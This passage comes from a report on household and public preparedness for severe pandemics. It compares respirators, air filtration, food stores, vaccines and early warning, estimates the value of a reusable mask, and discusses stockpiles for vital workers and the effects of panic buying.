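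He is more hopeful about the long run. Anything that copies itself has to take in nutrients and run delicate machinery, so he reasons that some molecule should always be able to disrupt it. AI might one day design many such molecules within days after a new pathogen is identified. He calls the idea speculative and does not expect it to be ready within a few years.

### The case for a vaccine in 100 days

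People who put medicine first argue that the way to deal with unpredictable threats is to make countermeasures quickly. Inglesby (2019) told the US Senate that this ability would be "pivotal" because new threats can appear far more quickly than defences against them.

Under the American version of the 100-day goal, as Patel and colleagues describe it in the RAND report, developers would have a candidate vaccine within 100 days of officials recognising a serious threat, and enough doses for the whole country 30 days after approval. Researchers can do much of the work beforehand by testing prototype vaccines against the main families of viruses, arranging trial sites and keeping factories ready. For an mRNA vaccine, they would then insert the new virus's genetic sequence into a process that already works.

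Unlike barriers such as respirators, vaccines also protect people while they eat, sleep and hug their children, and they don't require a fit test. COVID-19 vaccines saved millions of lives, including those of people who had stopped wearing masks. AI may further shorten vaccine development. Kaelber expects AI tools in biology to produce cures before they cause harm.

Vaccines may arrive too late. The first COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year. Snyder-Beattie points out that Omicron infected roughly 80 per cent of China's population within six weeks, so even a vaccine ready in 100 days could come far too late. Vaccine factories also need staff and supplies during the emergency, and he says some COVID-19 vaccines had more than 200 components from many countries.

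Measures that slow an epidemic make a fast vaccine more useful. In RAND's fast scenario, the vaccine arrives 51 days after half of vital workers have been infected. If the growth rate were about 40 per cent lower, with infections doubling every 5.7 days instead of every 3.43, the vaccine would arrive just as infections reached half of those workers. Households also need both kinds of protection. They need barriers for the first four or five months even if the 100-day plan succeeds, and they need a vaccine because few families could keep up strict precautions for years.

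### Breathing and other routes into the body

People can boil water, cook food and cover wounds, but they have to keep breathing. In rich countries, clean water and sewers have ended most waterborne epidemics, while respiratory diseases still cause pandemics.

Pathogens can also enter through the eyes, but Snyder-Beattie says the lungs have about 10,000 times the surface area. Surface area is only a rough guide to dose, because people draw air into their lungs while particles have to drift onto their eyes. If dose were proportional to surface area, someone in a respirator with a protection factor of 200 would still get 50 times as much through the lungs as through the eyes, and goggles would add little protection from floating particles. Goggles are more useful when a patient coughs in a carer's face, and they discourage people from rubbing their eyes. Patel and colleagues expect goggles,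 face shields and gloves to be plentiful in an emergency and easy to improvise.

The case for respirators is weaker for diseases that do not spread through the air. HIV spreads mainly through sex and blood and has killed about 40 million people. Mosquitoes carry Zika, cholera spreads in water, and mpox passes mostly through close physical contact. Respirators would do almost nothing to stop these diseases from spreading in their usual ways. Other precautions exist for each, such as condoms, treated water and insect repellent, but a household has to learn how a new disease spreads before it can choose among them. Soap, bleach and gloves are cheap enough to keep in the meantime.

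### Whether two respirators are enough

According to Snyder-Beattie, a good elastomeric respirator without a valve has a protection factor of about 100 in both directions. If the infected person and the healthy person each wear one, the combined factor is about 10,000. He believes practically nothing, not even measles, gets through.

Even in the earlier example of the very infectious child with measles, the 10,000-fold reduction from two good respirators would cut the relative's three-hour dose from 576 quanta to 0.058, leaving a 6 per cent chance of infection. If the relative gave three hours of care a day for ten days, the chance would rise to 44 per cent. Adding the 300 m³/h filter would lower it to 7 per cent. Two good respirators therefore protect very well during a short meeting, but a carer also needs clean air.

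Fit is a larger uncertainty. Snyder-Beattie expects his preferred model to fit about 90 per cent of faces on the first try without training. If each respirator cut the dose only 22-fold, the earlier estimate for elastomerics without fit testing, the two together would cut it about 480-fold, and the relative would have a 70 per cent chance of infection in the first three hours.

The plan also assumes that people will keep their respirators on because infection would mean near-certain death. That is plausible for a trip to the pharmacy, but less so for a parent with a frightened toddler. Snyder-Beattie names human error among the plan's biggest weaknesses, and said he had not yet worn a respirator for a full working week. He also describes COVID-19 as deadly enough to kill many people but perhaps not deadly enough to make people take drastic measures. Pandemics of that kind are more likely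 than ones that kill almost everyone, so motivation to wear a respirator may be weakest in the pandemics a household is most likely to face.

### What an early warning is worth

Most people will not wear a respirator until someone warns them of a threat. A workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, reports that attackers are widely expected to use biological agents covertly, which makes timely detection central to defence.

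In RAND's silent scenario, infections double every 1.6 days and half the population is infected by day 44, before anyone has symptoms. Patel and colleagues want their sewage and nasal-swab system to raise the alarm before 1 per cent of people have caught the disease. They put its cost at roughly $260 million a year. At the growth rate in RAND's scenario, infections would rise from 1 per cent to 50 per cent of the population in about nine days.

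A simple calculation shows how much the timing of the alarm matters to a household. Suppose R0 is 3 and everyone else carries on as normal, so that 94 per cent of people eventually catch the disease. One household has the same exposure as everyone else until the alarm, then cuts its exposure to a tenth for the rest of the epidemic.

| Share of population infected at the alarm | Chance that a household member is ever infected |
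|---|---|
| 1% | 25% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 50% | 60% |

A household that took the same precautions from the first day would also have a risk of about 25 per cent. A warning at 1 per cent is therefore almost as good as one on the first day for a family that already has respirators. A family that still has to order them would benefit much more from an earlier warning, but detecting an outbreak at 0.1 per cent takes roughly ten times as much genetic sequencing and, at this growth rate, gains only about five days.

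An alarm may also be hard to interpret. Patel and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar genetic sequence does not show how severe the disease is, especially if nobody has symptoms. Officials would have to ask people to change their lives before any doctor had seen a case. If they investigated for a week before warning the public, infections could rise from 1 to about 20 per cent of the population.

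*Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* argues for defences such as air filtration and far-UVC, which can run all the time, without waiting for an outbreak to be detected. Patel and colleagues think precautions taken before anyone knows of an outbreak might work in milder cases, but that close contact would still cause many infections in the worst ones. Once an outbreak was detected, nobody could tell who was infected, so they suggest that vital workers might need to wear respirators at home and sleep in separate rooms. Rapid tests would be little help at first, since even the ambitious American plan allows 90 days to produce them.

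### Household measures in five situations

The ratings in the table apply to an airborne pathogen and a household that already owns the equipment. They are judgements based on the evidence and calculations in the earlier sections.

| Measure | Faster spread | Spread before symptoms | Existing drugs fail | Several outbreaks at once | Pathogen persists outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted reusable respirator | Strong, but lapses matter more | Strong after a warning | No change | Strong while spare filters last | Weak at RAND's assumed concentration |
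| Open windows | Moderate | Moderate if already a habit | No change | No change | Harmful |
| Portable air filter | Moderate, weak at close range | Moderate if already running | No change | No change while power lasts | About 20-fold indoors with windows shut |
| Far-UVC lamp | Moderate, varies by pathogen | Moderate if already on | No change | No change while power lasts | Uncertain |
| Stored food and staying home | Strong if people start early | Weak without a warning | No change | Strong until supplies run out | Weak, because outdoor air leaks in |
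| Separate room for the sick | Strong if immediate | Weak unless everyone sleeps apart | No change | No change | Weak, because the source is outdoors |
| Pressurised clean room | Rarely needed | Rarely needed | No change | Rarely needed | Best in theory, but unproven |
| Stored antivirals or antibiotics | Only against a matching pathogen | Only against a matching pathogen | Useless | May match one outbreak and not another | Unlikely to last long enough |

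If drugs fail against the pathogen, the physical measures still work as well, and they become more valuable because more infected people will die.

Several outbreaks at once would mainly leave a household with less time and less outside help. In RAND's fast scenario, starting with ten infections instead of one would move the halfway point about 11 days earlier. Neighbouring regions would also have fewer doctors and supplies to spare. *Review of potential high leverage and inexpensive mitigations for reducing risk* advises planners to check that countermeasures would still be available when transport and infrastructure fail too. For a household, that means preferring equipment that works without deliveries or mains power, and a respirator meets that requirement better than anything else in the table.

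On respirators, experts disagree most about how well a pathogen would persist outdoors. Snyder-Beattie expects only traces of mirror bacteria in the environment and sees a decent chance that a protection factor of 100 would be enough. Someone who spends four hours a day outdoors breathes about 1,460 m³ of outdoor air in a year, and a factor of 100 reduces that to the equivalent of 15 m³. If one bacterium is enough to infect, as RAND assumes, this protection would be enough only if the air contained fewer than one bacterium per 15 m³. RAND's guess of 10,000 per cubic metre is about 150,000 times higher. Nobody has the data to tell whether Snyder-Beattie's expectation or RAND's guess is closer to the truth.

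### Three meanings of scale

People who say that a defence "scales" may mean that it still works against a worse disease, that it can be used in one outbreak after another, or that it can protect a large population. Few measures do well on all three.

A pandemic's severity depends on how deadly and how contagious the disease is. A respirator prevents more deaths when the disease is deadlier, but a more contagious disease is harder to stop because people are exposed to a higher dose. ALLFED therefore favours reusable or powered respirators over disposable ones in an extreme pandemic.

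How often outbreaks happen affects what is worth storing. Snyder-Beattie cites an estimate that a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 has about an even chance of happening within 25 years. If the annual chance is constant, that means 24 per cent over ten years and 43 per cent over 20. He puts the shelf life of his preferred respirator at 20 years, but Patel and colleagues report that manufacturers typically allow five to ten years for facepieces and two to five for filters. Many households would have to replace the filters before they needed them. In use, a reusable respirator can last for thousands of work shifts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. Food, by contrast, has to be bought again after each long stay at home, and each new disease may need its own vaccine.

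The number of people a defence can protect depends on manufacturing capacity and on how other people behave. A whole country could not stay at home for long, which is the reason to stockpile respirators for vital workers. Valveless respirators work better as more people wear them, because each one also filters the air its wearer breathes out, but factories can't make hundreds of millions in the first weeks of an emergency. Vaccines are slow to arrive but can then reach billions of people. Shelters, at $39,000 for four people, would protect the fewest.

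### Preventing the pandemic instead

Money spent on barriers could instead go towards preventing a pandemic. Snyder-Beattie calls prevention "Plan A" and spends most of his budget on it. His team funds safeguards on AI models and better screening for dangerous sequences by companies that make DNA to order.

In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, experts estimated that mandatory DNA screening and stronger AI safeguards would together cut the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent. These figures are guesses, but a reduction of that size would protect everyone, including people who would never buy or wear a respirator. Scientists' agreement not to make mirror bacteria may have cost even less. Snyder-Beattie thinks it cut the danger by a factor of two to four, which is more than one could reasonably expect from untested shelters.

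Prevention also has limits. Kaelber doubts that stronger safeguards on chatbots will do as much against biological threats as against cyberattacks, because the most important AI tools for biological design are not chatbots. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* argues that better prevention only delays an eventual pandemic. Even so, a ten-year delay would give researchers more time to improve vaccines and respirators.

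Large programmes can pay for both prevention and preparedness. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers AI safeguards and DNA screening alongside detection, emergency response and resilience. For a government or large donor with limited money, prevention probably averts more harm per dollar than equipping every home. But a household can't buy a safer AI model or inspect a DNA order. If it gives $50 to a group campaigning for better screening, it lowers everyone's risk by an amount too small to measure, whereas a $50 respirator could greatly reduce one person's chance of infection in a pandemic.

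## What a household gains for its money

Equipment bought for a severe pandemic will most likely expire unused. *You Should Get a Reusable Mask* (Kaufman, 2025) calculates whether a single respirator is still worth buying.

### Kaufman's estimate

COVID-19 killed about 0.2 per cent of the world's people, and the 1918 influenza about 2.5 per cent. Kaufman uses these two pandemics to estimate a person's chance of dying in a pandemic at perhaps 0.02 per cent a year, or 0.2 per cent over the ten years that an unused mask should last. He assumes that owning a mask halves this risk. The mask then lowers the chance of death by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, which is worth $14,000 if a life is valued at $14 million. The mask costs $30 to $60. Kaufman leaves out engineered pathogens to keep the estimate conservative.

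The $14 million is the value the US government puts on preventing a death when it assesses transport safety rules. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025. Economists derive such values from surveys and from the extra pay people get for dangerous jobs, then scale up from small risks to one death. The figure is equivalent to paying about $14 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of death. If $14 million seems too high, a $60 mask is still worth buying, on Kaufman's other inputs, for anyone who values their own life at more than $60,000.

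### The chance of dying in a pandemic

The average is uncertain because it is based on only two pandemics, and 1918 accounts for more than nine-tenths of it. Without 1918, the annual chance falls to about 0.002 per cent. *Global health 2050* counts at least four influenza pandemics and two coronavirus outbreaks between 1918 and COVID-19, all far less deadly. Including them would barely change the average, but they show that most pandemics in a mask owner's lifetime will probably be mild.

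Simulations give a figure close to Kaufman's. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated the coming year 100,000 times and got an average of 2.5 million deaths from respiratory pandemics. The average for the United States is 0.022 per cent of the population a year, excluding deliberate and accidental releases. But the 1.4 per cent of simulated outbreaks that killed more than 50 million people caused 68 per cent of the deaths, so the average depends mostly on disasters with hardly any historical record.

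In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) estimated that influenza pandemics would kill an average of 720,000 people a year, only 28,000 of them in high-income countries. Those countries have roughly 1.2 billion people, so the risk per person is about 0.002 per cent a year, a tenth of Kaufman's figure. Jamison worked on both studies, so the gap comes more from differences in models and data than from rival schools of thought. Grilo (2024), in *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, also points to a long decline in pandemic deaths as a share of population, but Madhav and colleagues cite evidence that diseases are jumping from animals to people more often.

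In the simulations, the worldwide annual risk also varies with age. It is 0.009 per cent for people aged 10 to 19, 0.03 per cent for those aged 20 to 59 and 0.15 per cent for those over 80.

### What owning the mask adds

Halving the risk of infection can require cutting the dose by much more than half. If a disease has an R0 of 3, someone who takes no precautions has a 94 per cent chance of catching it. By the dose formula, halving that chance takes a 4.4-fold cut in dose. Elastomeric respirators used without fit testing cut the dose 22-fold on average, so a person would have to wear one for about 81 per cent of their exposure. If a third of the exposure happens at home with the mask off, the chance of infection falls only to 64 per cent, a reduction of about a third.

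Under the same conditions, disposable N95s that cut the dose 11-fold would leave a 67 per cent chance. Kaufman compares the mask with having nothing, so people who already own plenty of N95s gain far less from it than he calculates, until their supply runs out. One reusable respirator can replace hundreds of disposables, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

Buying a mask early is also worth less if the buyer could still get one after an outbreak begins. A reader of *You Should Get a Reusable Mask* on the forum LessWrong suggested waiting, because even if the price doubled, a person would buy one mask instead of ten over a century. The reply was that good masks were almost unavailable at the start of COVID-19, and that a worse pandemic would empty the shops faster. Another reader told Kaufman that replacement filters took two to three months to arrive in April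 2020. The Center for Health Security expects such shortages to recur. If a late buyer has an even chance of getting a mask in time, buying early is worth half as much, which is still $7,000 with Kaufman's other inputs.

Finally, the owner has to find the mask, get it to seal and be willing to wear it. One person in the LessWrong discussion had isolated for over a year during COVID-19 and still felt too awkward to wear a big, brightly coloured respirator. Another left a reusable mask off during a flight for the same reason and caught a cold. Fit is easier to deal with beforehand. Kaufman (2025), in *Elastomeric Fitting Session*, invites people to try several models.

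If the mask has an 80 per cent chance of turning up in working order and an 80 per cent chance of fitting, the one-third reduction above shrinks to about 20 per cent on average. The second row of the table uses that figure.

| Case | Annual chance of dying | Cut in risk from the mask | Chance of having no mask otherwise | Gain over ten years | Value at $14 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman's estimate | 0.02% | 50% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | $14,000 |
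| Imperfect use, and an even chance of buying later | 0.02% | 20% | 50% | 1 in 5,000 | $2,800 |
| Pessimistic | 0.005% | 10% | 100% | 1 in 20,000 | $700 |
| Low figures throughout | 0.002% | 10% | 50% | 1 in 100,000 | $140 |

Kaufman notes that even a benefit 100 times smaller than his estimate would justify the purchase. The last row shows that case, where the benefit is close to the minimum that would make the mask worth buying. Two hours spent choosing and fitting a $60 mask, valued at $25 an hour, bring the total cost to $110.

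The mask is a good purchase under almost any reasonable assumptions, but so are many other things. At $14 million per life, a $500 lamp would be worth buying if it lowered the household's combined risk of death by at least 1 in 28,000. One LessWrong reader compared the argument to Pascal's wager, in which a big enough prize justifies any bet, and asked how many other purchases were just as good. The same reader said that a bearded man with an N95 would gain more by shaving than by buying a reusable mask. No household can buy everything that is worth buying by this measure, so it needs to know what to buy first.

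### What a higher risk from AI would change

The effect of AI on this calculation depends much more on how deadly an engineered pandemic would be than on how often one would happen. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the increase described earlier would bring expected deaths from lone attackers to 14,000 a year, or 50,000 in a worse scenario. Among 8 billion people, 14,000 deaths a year is an annual risk of about 0.0002 per cent per person, which adds only 1 per cent to Kaufman's base rate. However, the estimate has a range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths, and it excludes attacks by states and larger groups.

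The biology experts' higher forecast was a 1.5 per cent annual chance of a human-caused epidemic. It assumed a level of AI skill in virology that models have had since April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. If such an epidemic killed 1.4 million people on average, it would again add about 1 per cent to the base rate. If it killed 2.5 per cent of humanity, as the 1918 influenza did, the annual chance of dying in a pandemic would nearly triple to 0.058 per cent, and Kaufman's mask would be worth about $40,000.

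Forecasts of the worst outcomes fall between these two. In a 2022 tournament covered in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, skilled generalist forecasters gave a 0.8 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and biorisk experts gave 3 per cent. Spread evenly over the years, these forecasts work out to at least a 0.001 to 0.004 per cent yearly risk of death for the average person, but they predate today's AI.

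The mask is worth buying even without the added risk from AI, so that risk mainly strengthens the case for the next few purchases. It is also a reason to buy soon, because the danger may rise while the equipment is still usable.

### Kaufman's shopping list

Kaufman (2026), in *Personal Effort to Reduce Biorisk*, asked what one person could do along the lines of ten large biosecurity projects that a grant-maker had proposed. His September list has reusable masks at about $30 a person, an air purifier at $165, possibly a far-UVC lamp at $500, a particle counter at $70, and three months of food at about $9 per person per year. He did not rank the items but wished someone would.

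Equipment for a family of four costs $855, and the lamp accounts for well over half of that. The particle counter does not protect anyone directly, and Kaufman thinks using it to test respirators takes too much work.

The $9 a year for food comes from *Storing Food* (Kaufman, 2026), in which a pound of pasta and a can of beans feed one person for a day and cost $2, so three months of food costs $180. A family that regularly eats and replaces its stored food loses only the return on that money, which at 5 per cent is $9 a year. Kaufman assumes that going without food in a three-month famine carries a 5 per cent chance of death, and values a life at $10 million. On those figures, storing the food is worthwhile if the annual chance of such a famine is at least 0.002 per cent. For someone who buys rice and beans once and leaves them for ten years, the threshold is 0.004 per cent.

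That argument treats the food as insurance against famine. If shops stay open during a pandemic, the same food is worth less because it only saves trips. The cost can also be lower or higher than $9. Economists quoted in Rice Magazine's *Home Economics* estimate that stocking up when prices are good returns 54 per cent on average. The return falls as the cupboard fills, so the first few weeks of food may save money. A family that carries credit-card debt at 25 per cent would pay $45 a year per person to keep the full three months of food.

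### Norman's case for stopping early

*When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?* (Norman, 2026) recommends much less. Norman reasons that preparation is useless if AI kills everyone and unnecessary if life goes on much as before, so it helps only in a "messy middle", where things go badly wrong but people can still affect their own chances. Nobody knows which disaster will come, so Norman favours cheap measures that help in several: a reusable respirator, better cybersecurity, and enough food, water and medicine for one or two weeks without normal services. Norman advises people to stop after about a week's effort and a few hundred pounds, and go back to helping prevent disasters.

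Preparing for more than pandemics is sensible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, weapons and cyberattacks were among the risks with the highest expected severity. Stored water is useful in any water outage, including one caused by a cyberattack, when a respirator would not help.

The middle range Norman describes is wider than it first appears, because a respirator could still save its wearer from a pathogen that killed most of the people it infected. Respirators and purifiers are also useful in ordinary years because they remove wildfire smoke. The advice to stop is sound mainly because returns diminish. In the earlier sickroom example, the first filter cut the carer's risk by 63 percentage points and the second by only 13. Preparation also takes time. Forty hours valued at $25 an hour come to $1,000, which is more than everything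 on Kaufman's list costs for four people, and most households could do the useful part in a weekend.

### Three households

The best order depends on where a household's exposure comes from and how much cash it has. The orders below are judgements.

| Order | Couple who can work remotely | Nurse with children | Low-income family in a shared flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two respirators | Respirator without a valve, and spare filters | Respirator for each adult who goes out to work |
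| 2 | Prescriptions and four weeks of food | Respirator for the other carer, and masks that fit the children | Prescriptions and a week of food, bought gradually |
| 3 | Air purifier | Air purifier for a sickroom | Savings for unpaid days off |
| 4 | More food, if there is space | Two weeks of food and a childcare plan | Homemade air filter |
| Leave until last | Lamp, particle counter | Lamp, particle counter | Lamp, particle counter, three months of food |

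The couple can avoid most exposure by staying in. In the earlier shopping example, respirators or monthly shopping alone cut an 18 per cent risk to 2 or 2.5 per cent. Doing both would cut it to about 0.25 per cent. The respirators cost $60 and four weeks of food costs about $112 at Kaufman's prices, though the couple will eat the food anyway. A purifier brings the total to $337, which is within Norman's limit.

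The nurse has to go out, so stored food does little to protect this family at first. If each of 100 shifts carries a 0.5 per cent chance of infection, the nurse's total risk is 39 per cent. If the disease also spreads at home as readily as Omicron did, each child's risk of catching it from the nurse is about 17 per cent. A respirator that cuts the nurse's dose tenfold lowers the nurse's risk to 5 per cent and each child's to 2 per cent. Without the respirator, measures that halved the spread at home would lower each child's risk only to 8 per cent, and an air purifier alone costs more than five times as much as the respirator.

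The nurse should ask the hospital now whether it would allow a personal respirator. Hospitals have rarely used elastomerics, and *Elastomeric Respirators for COVID 19 and the Next* notes that manufacturers did not design the current models mainly for health care. A model without a valve also protects patients, though Kaufman's readers were told that such masks are hard to find with the highest-rated filters. The smallest mask Kaufman knows of is a child's version of the Flo Mask, which the family should try on the children before relying on it.

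The third family is short of cash and space. Fan and colleagues report that people with lower incomes generally put a lower dollar value on reducing their risk of death. This reflects their tighter budgets, not the worth of their lives, since $60 spent on masks may be $60 less for heating. Three months of food for four people would cost $720 up front and need more cupboard space than a shared kitchen has. When Kaufman lived in apartments, he stored little beyond some extra pasta.

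This family should start with what is free: refilling prescriptions early, and agreeing with the flatmates that anyone who falls ill will stay in one room with the door shut. The first purchase should be a $30 respirator for an adult who works outside the home, or a few disposable N95s if $30 is too much. After that, saving money may help more than buying equipment. For someone who earns $100 a day without sick pay, the price of a far-UVC lamp would cover five days at home after a risky exposure. If $70 is left over, the family can build a fan filter and run it where they sleep, since nobody will be wearing a mask there, and move it to the sickroom if a flatmate falls ill.

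## How household and public preparedness affect each other

A family with stored food and water can manage without outside help until its stores run out. After that, it needs a working water plant, whose staff must be well enough to come in. The family's purchases also affect other people. Buying protective equipment when there is no shortage can add to the supply, but buying it during a shortage may leave a nurse without a mask.

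### How households depend on vital workers

Patel and colleagues trace in the RAND report how the food supply depends on other industries. Farmers need fertiliser, fertiliser plants need electricity, power stations need fuel, and fuel companies need pipelines and lorries. Lorry drivers need working phone networks and some protection from robbery. If any of these fails for long, shops run out of food.

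RAND assumes in its calculations that vital workers miss work only if they are ill or dead. Many would also stay away out of fear or to look after relatives. The Federation of American Scientists cites a government plan that projects absences of up to 40 per cent of workers in an extreme pandemic, and ALLFED warns that large-scale absence could be catastrophic for vital industries. In a 2006 survey of health department staff in Maryland, nearly half said they would probably not report for work during an influenza pandemic. Most such workers did keep working through COVID-19, but that is weak evidence of what they would do if a disease killed a large share of the people it infected.

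RAND's plan for the fast scenario equips only workplaces, but workers can also catch the disease from their families. Suppose someone else falls ill first in the homes of 5 per cent of America's 16 million vital workers. If the disease spreads at home as easily as Omicron did, about 340,000 workers would catch it from a relative. Halving the spread within those homes would prevent about 170,000 of those infections. Protecting workers' homes, for example with sickroom filters, therefore also helps keep essential services such as electricity running.

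### RAND's stockpile for vital workers

The figure of 16 million is based on a 2007 estimate by a federal advisory council, which counted about 17 million critical workers and classed 12 million of them as most critical. Patel and colleagues adjusted both numbers for labour force growth, to 19 and 14 million, and settled on about 16 million.

One proposal is to provide one valveless elastomeric respirator for each worker. Buying them all within a year would cost about $800 million, at an assumed $50 each, because manufacturers would have to expand quickly. Spreading the purchases over three to five years would lower the price to $25 each and the total to $400 million.

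The plan also needs about 10 million portable air filters. Patel and colleagues allow each worker 100 m² of floor under a three-metre ceiling, or 4.8 billion m³ of air in total. Changing that air 2.5 times an hour takes 12 billion m³ of clean air an hour, and a homemade box filter delivers about 1,200 m³ an hour. At $50 to $100 each, the filters would cost $500 million to $1 billion. The whole plan would cost $0.9 to $1.8 billion, or roughly $3 to $5 per American.

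These prices don't include storing the stock or replacing it when it expires. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that employers would spend about $3 a year per worker on reusable respirators. For 16 million workers, that is $48 million a year.

*The Four Pillars*, Snyder-Beattie's post about the defence plan described earlier, cites studies suggesting that America would need to protect between 12 and 45 million workers to keep its infrastructure from collapsing. If the upper figure is right, RAND's stockpile would cover just over a third of them. The Federation of American Scientists uses a broader count of 50 million essential workers, many of whom could probably stay home for a few months in a deadly pandemic.

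| Proposal | Respirators | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, within one year | 16 million | $50 | $800 million |
| RAND, over three to five years | 16 million | $25 | $400 million |
| Snyder-Beattie, paid for by donors | 30 million | $5 to $10 | $150 to $300 million |
| Every American, at Snyder-Beattie's price | 340 million | $10 | $3.4 billion |

Snyder-Beattie told the 80,000 Hours podcast that cheaper silicone and a single central filter could help meet price targets of $10, and perhaps $5, per respirator. At the $25 that RAND assumes for bulk orders, 30 million respirators would cost $750 million.

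Making sure respirators fit would take more work than the budgets suggest. Patel and colleagues want enough equipment to fit-test all 16 million workers within a week. Hospitals in the trial described earlier needed seven minutes per person. At that rate, this would take about 27,000 testers working ten hours a day for all seven days. Employers could instead test workers gradually in normal times.

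### What governments and donors have bought

The Strategic National Stockpile, the US federal reserve of emergency medical supplies, held about 540 million disposable N95s in 2022. According to the Federation of American Scientists, that would last 50 million workers about ten days at one mask a day. At the same rate, the 16 million workers RAND counts would use them up in 34 days, about a quarter of the time that even RAND's ambitious vaccine schedule requires. Many states have also begun to discard masks they bought in 2020.

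Progress on reusable respirators has been slow. The national stockpile ran a pilot programme for valveless models in 2021. *The Four Pillars* reports that two federal departments bought about 2.7 million elastomeric respirators in 2023 and 2024. That would be enough for one in six of the workers RAND counts as vital, but it is unclear how many have valves or who would receive them. Patel and colleagues knew of no large stockpile of valveless models in 2025.

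In *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked the government to start with 200,000 reusable respirators, for about $10 million. It was still making the case a year later in *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies* (2025). The government does not publish the full contents of the stockpile, but the centre believes the stockpile relies heavily on disposable masks, according to *Two recent grants supporting next-gen PPE policy advocacy* by Founders Pledge, a charity that gave the centre $539,800 for this campaign.

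To help fill the gap, Snyder-Beattie's team has funded ProEquip, which aims to stockpile and distribute enough protective equipment for America's essential workers. ProEquip was still working towards that goal in 2026, and no figures for its stock appear to be public. Households therefore cannot count on receiving its respirators.

Stockpiles also need regular checks. Occupational Health & Safety's *New NIOSH Bulletin Explains How to Sample and Test Stockpiled Respirators* (2026) describes federal advice to run three laboratory tests on 40 respirators chosen at random from each production lot. If a tenth of a lot were faulty, a sample of 40 would almost certainly include at least one faulty respirator. A family with four respirators can't spare any for testing, so it has to rely on expiry dates and careful storage.

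Getting respirators to workers quickly may be harder than buying them. *The Four Pillars* sets a target of delivering them within 24 hours. One reader doubted that America's emergency agency could do this during a global crisis, and another suggested using the military's supply network. The national stockpile normally sends supplies to states that request them, and each state then decides who gets them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes avoiding much of the delay this causes by keeping a respirator for each critical worker at the workplace, where it would take up about as much room as a large coffee mug.

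### Buying before a crisis and during one

Factories can't expand quickly, so in the first weeks of an emergency, an extra mask for one buyer usually means one fewer for someone else. Buying masks years earlier gives the manufacturer time to replace them and a reason to keep the production line open.

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the US government sent out about 85 million N95 respirators from the national stockpile, and some hospitals still ran short. The government never replaced most of the respirators. In 2019 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned that a pandemic could cause a massive worldwide surge in demand for protective equipment.

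According to the Heritage Foundation's *2 Presidents, 2 Books*, the stockpile held only about 12 million N95s by the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The article also cites an estimate that the country needed 300 million masks a month. At that rate, the stockpile would have lasted little more than a day. Manufacturers expected to raise output from 50 million to 80 million a month, about a quarter of the estimated need.

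The mask maker 3M reports that demand for protective equipment reached 20 to 40 times its normal level. According to the trade publication SupplyChainBrain, purchases of N95s and KN95s in March 2020 were up 14,000 per cent on a year earlier. Production grew far less, so the 14,000 per cent figure probably reflects very low purchases the year before and a rush to place orders, and it is a poor measure of how many masks people used.

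Families who bought N95s in spring 2020 were competing with hospitals for them, though households were only part of the problem. Sinha (2021) cites a study that attributes the shortage to small hospital reserves, a surge in demand, a neglected national stockpile and dependence on foreign factories. In February 2020 the US surgeon general told the public to stop buying masks, claiming they did not protect ordinary people but health workers needed them. About five weeks later, officials recommended face coverings for everyone. If most families had already owned respirators, officials could have recommended wearing them without worrying about hospital supplies.

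Households that buy respirators before a pandemic could also help keep factories running. If America replaced RAND's 16 million respirators every ten years, manufacturers would sell an average of 1.6 million a year. If one American in ten owned a respirator and replaced it on the same schedule, that would add 3.4 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists hopes that steady orders from employers would maintain domestic production without government payments for idle factories. Household orders could do the same, but less reliably, because people lose interest between pandemics. Buying imported respirators would support factories in other countries, which may ban exports in a crisis, as many did in 2020.

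During a shortage, households that already have working respirators should not buy more. Unopened N95s left over from building work or wildfire season may be more useful at a local clinic. Get Us PPE, which distributed donated equipment during COVID-19, found that smaller clinics, homeless shelters and carers for older people were largely shut out of the strained supply chain.

Governments can also ration the remaining supplies. From February 2020, Taiwan limited adults to two masks a week at a fixed low price, while the state paid for new production lines. Output rose from about two million masks a day to more than 15 million by May, and the government raised the ration. Taiwan already had a mask industry and a national health card that let pharmacies track purchases. Countries without these would find it harder to copy the scheme.

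### Panic buying of food

Using British shopping records, the economists O'Connell, de Paula and Smith found that sales of staples jumped before the first lockdown in 2020 mainly because more households than usual bought them. The average amount bought per trip rose only slightly. The economists concluded that limits on items per customer would probably not have prevented empty shelves, because few people were buying extreme amounts.

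Shops can run out of food when every household buys a little extra at the same time. If every family buys an extra week of food within three days, sales in those days more than triple. Spreading the same purchases over six months raises sales by about 4 per cent, which shops can easily supply. Families who have already stocked up can also avoid shopping during a rush, leaving more for people who could not afford to buy ahead.

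### A benefit the buyer does not get

A valveless respirator on an infected person protects everyone else in the room, whoever paid for it.

Suppose 11 people spend an hour in a 150 m³ pharmacy with three air changes an hour, and one is infected without knowing it. If that person emits 45 quanta an hour, the rate used earlier, the concentration in the air settles at 0.1 quanta per cubic metre. Each of the other ten inhales 0.1 quanta and has a 9.5 per cent chance of infection, so on average about one of them catches the disease. If the infected person wears a valveless respirator that cuts outgoing pathogen 22-fold, the average falls to 0.05, so the respirator prevents about 0.9 infections, all in other people.

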